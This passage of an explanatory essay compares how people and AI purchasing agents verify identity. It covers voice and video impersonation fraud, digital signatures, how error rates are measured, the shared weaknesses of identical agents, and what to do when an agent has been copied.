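In both schemes, the victims heard from two people who seemed independent, but the fraudsters had arranged both contacts. A second opinion is worth much more if the person seeking it chooses whom to ask and finds the number themselves, as the manufacturer's employee does by using the number in the original contract. Recognising the sales manager's voice adds little if software can copy it. A check elsewhere in the payment process can also help. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank approved a transfer of about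 $2.85 million for the same alleged group, but the bank's back office stopped it before the money left.

### What people and agents have in common

Long acquaintance helps both people and agents recognise others. The Dutch volunteers could match pictures that the students could not, and the purchasing agent can compare a new message with eight months of old ones. Both do best when their experience is varied. But people's appearance usually changes slowly enough for their friends to keep up, while a supplier can replace its agent's model overnight.

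Copying used to be the clearest difference between people and AI agents, because nobody can copy a living body, but anyone who has a model's files can copy the model exactly. This still gives people a large advantage in person. On a video call, the viewer receives only pictures and sound, which software can imitate, so the body's uniqueness offers little protection. An employee who knows the finance chief mainly from company videos has learned his face from the same material a forger would use.

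An agent's software can check a digital signature in a fraction of a second, but the calculation is far too long for people to do in their heads. The manufacturer's employee could use a phone or computer to check signatures, but would be relying on the device to do the calculation correctly and show the right name. A signed payment request would have helped Arup's employee only if the firm had required one and he had refused to pay without it.

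How often an agent's test fails is also easier to measure, because an operator can run the same test on ten thousand messages from known senders and count the mistakes. Measuring this in people takes an experiment like the one in Sydney, where the officers varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Human performance also changes during the day. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people got worse at spotting impostors over a single long session, and less accurate under time pressure. But an agent's measured rate of false acceptances depends on which impostors the operator tries.

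Consistency also has a drawback. A fraudster who gets past one passport officer may fail with the next, because they notice different things. If a company runs fifty purchasing agents on identical software, a message that deceives one will probably deceive the rest. Using a different model for some of the checks would reduce this risk, much as a bank may have a second employee approve large payments.

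### Where the comparison fails

A sales manager's face, voice and memories belong to one body, and the manager can't hand them to a successor on leaving the company. When people hear a friend's voice through a door, they assume the rest of the friend is there too. A purchasing agent that recognises one part of another agent can't make the same assumption, because an agent's parts can be separated.

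Young notes that recognising a face is not especially urgent for the brain, because a person's identity doesn't change during an encounter, whereas their mood can change in an instant. An agent can switch models or come under someone else's control between two messages, so the purchasing agent has to keep checking identity, much as people keep checking mood.

The comparison with people fails most clearly when an agent has been copied. If two people both claim to be Anna Berg, the supplier's sales manager, at most one of them is right. Even identical twins have separate bodies and pasts, so a customer with enough evidence could find out which is Anna. But if an engineer has duplicated the sales agent with its key and memory, both copies may be telling the truth. Better tests won't help because there is no impostor to find, and choosing either copy is neither a false acceptance nor a false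 rejection.

The customer then needs a rule about which copy may act, like those that designers of lineage systems have proposed for forks. Ordinary business practice is a better model for this than face recognition. Two employees may both have authority to sign for the supplier. Customers check that the person signing has that authority and that the other hasn't already sold them the same goods, without asking which of them is really the company. The purchasing agent could likewise check whether the supplier allows this copy to accept order 201 and whether the other copy has already accepted it.
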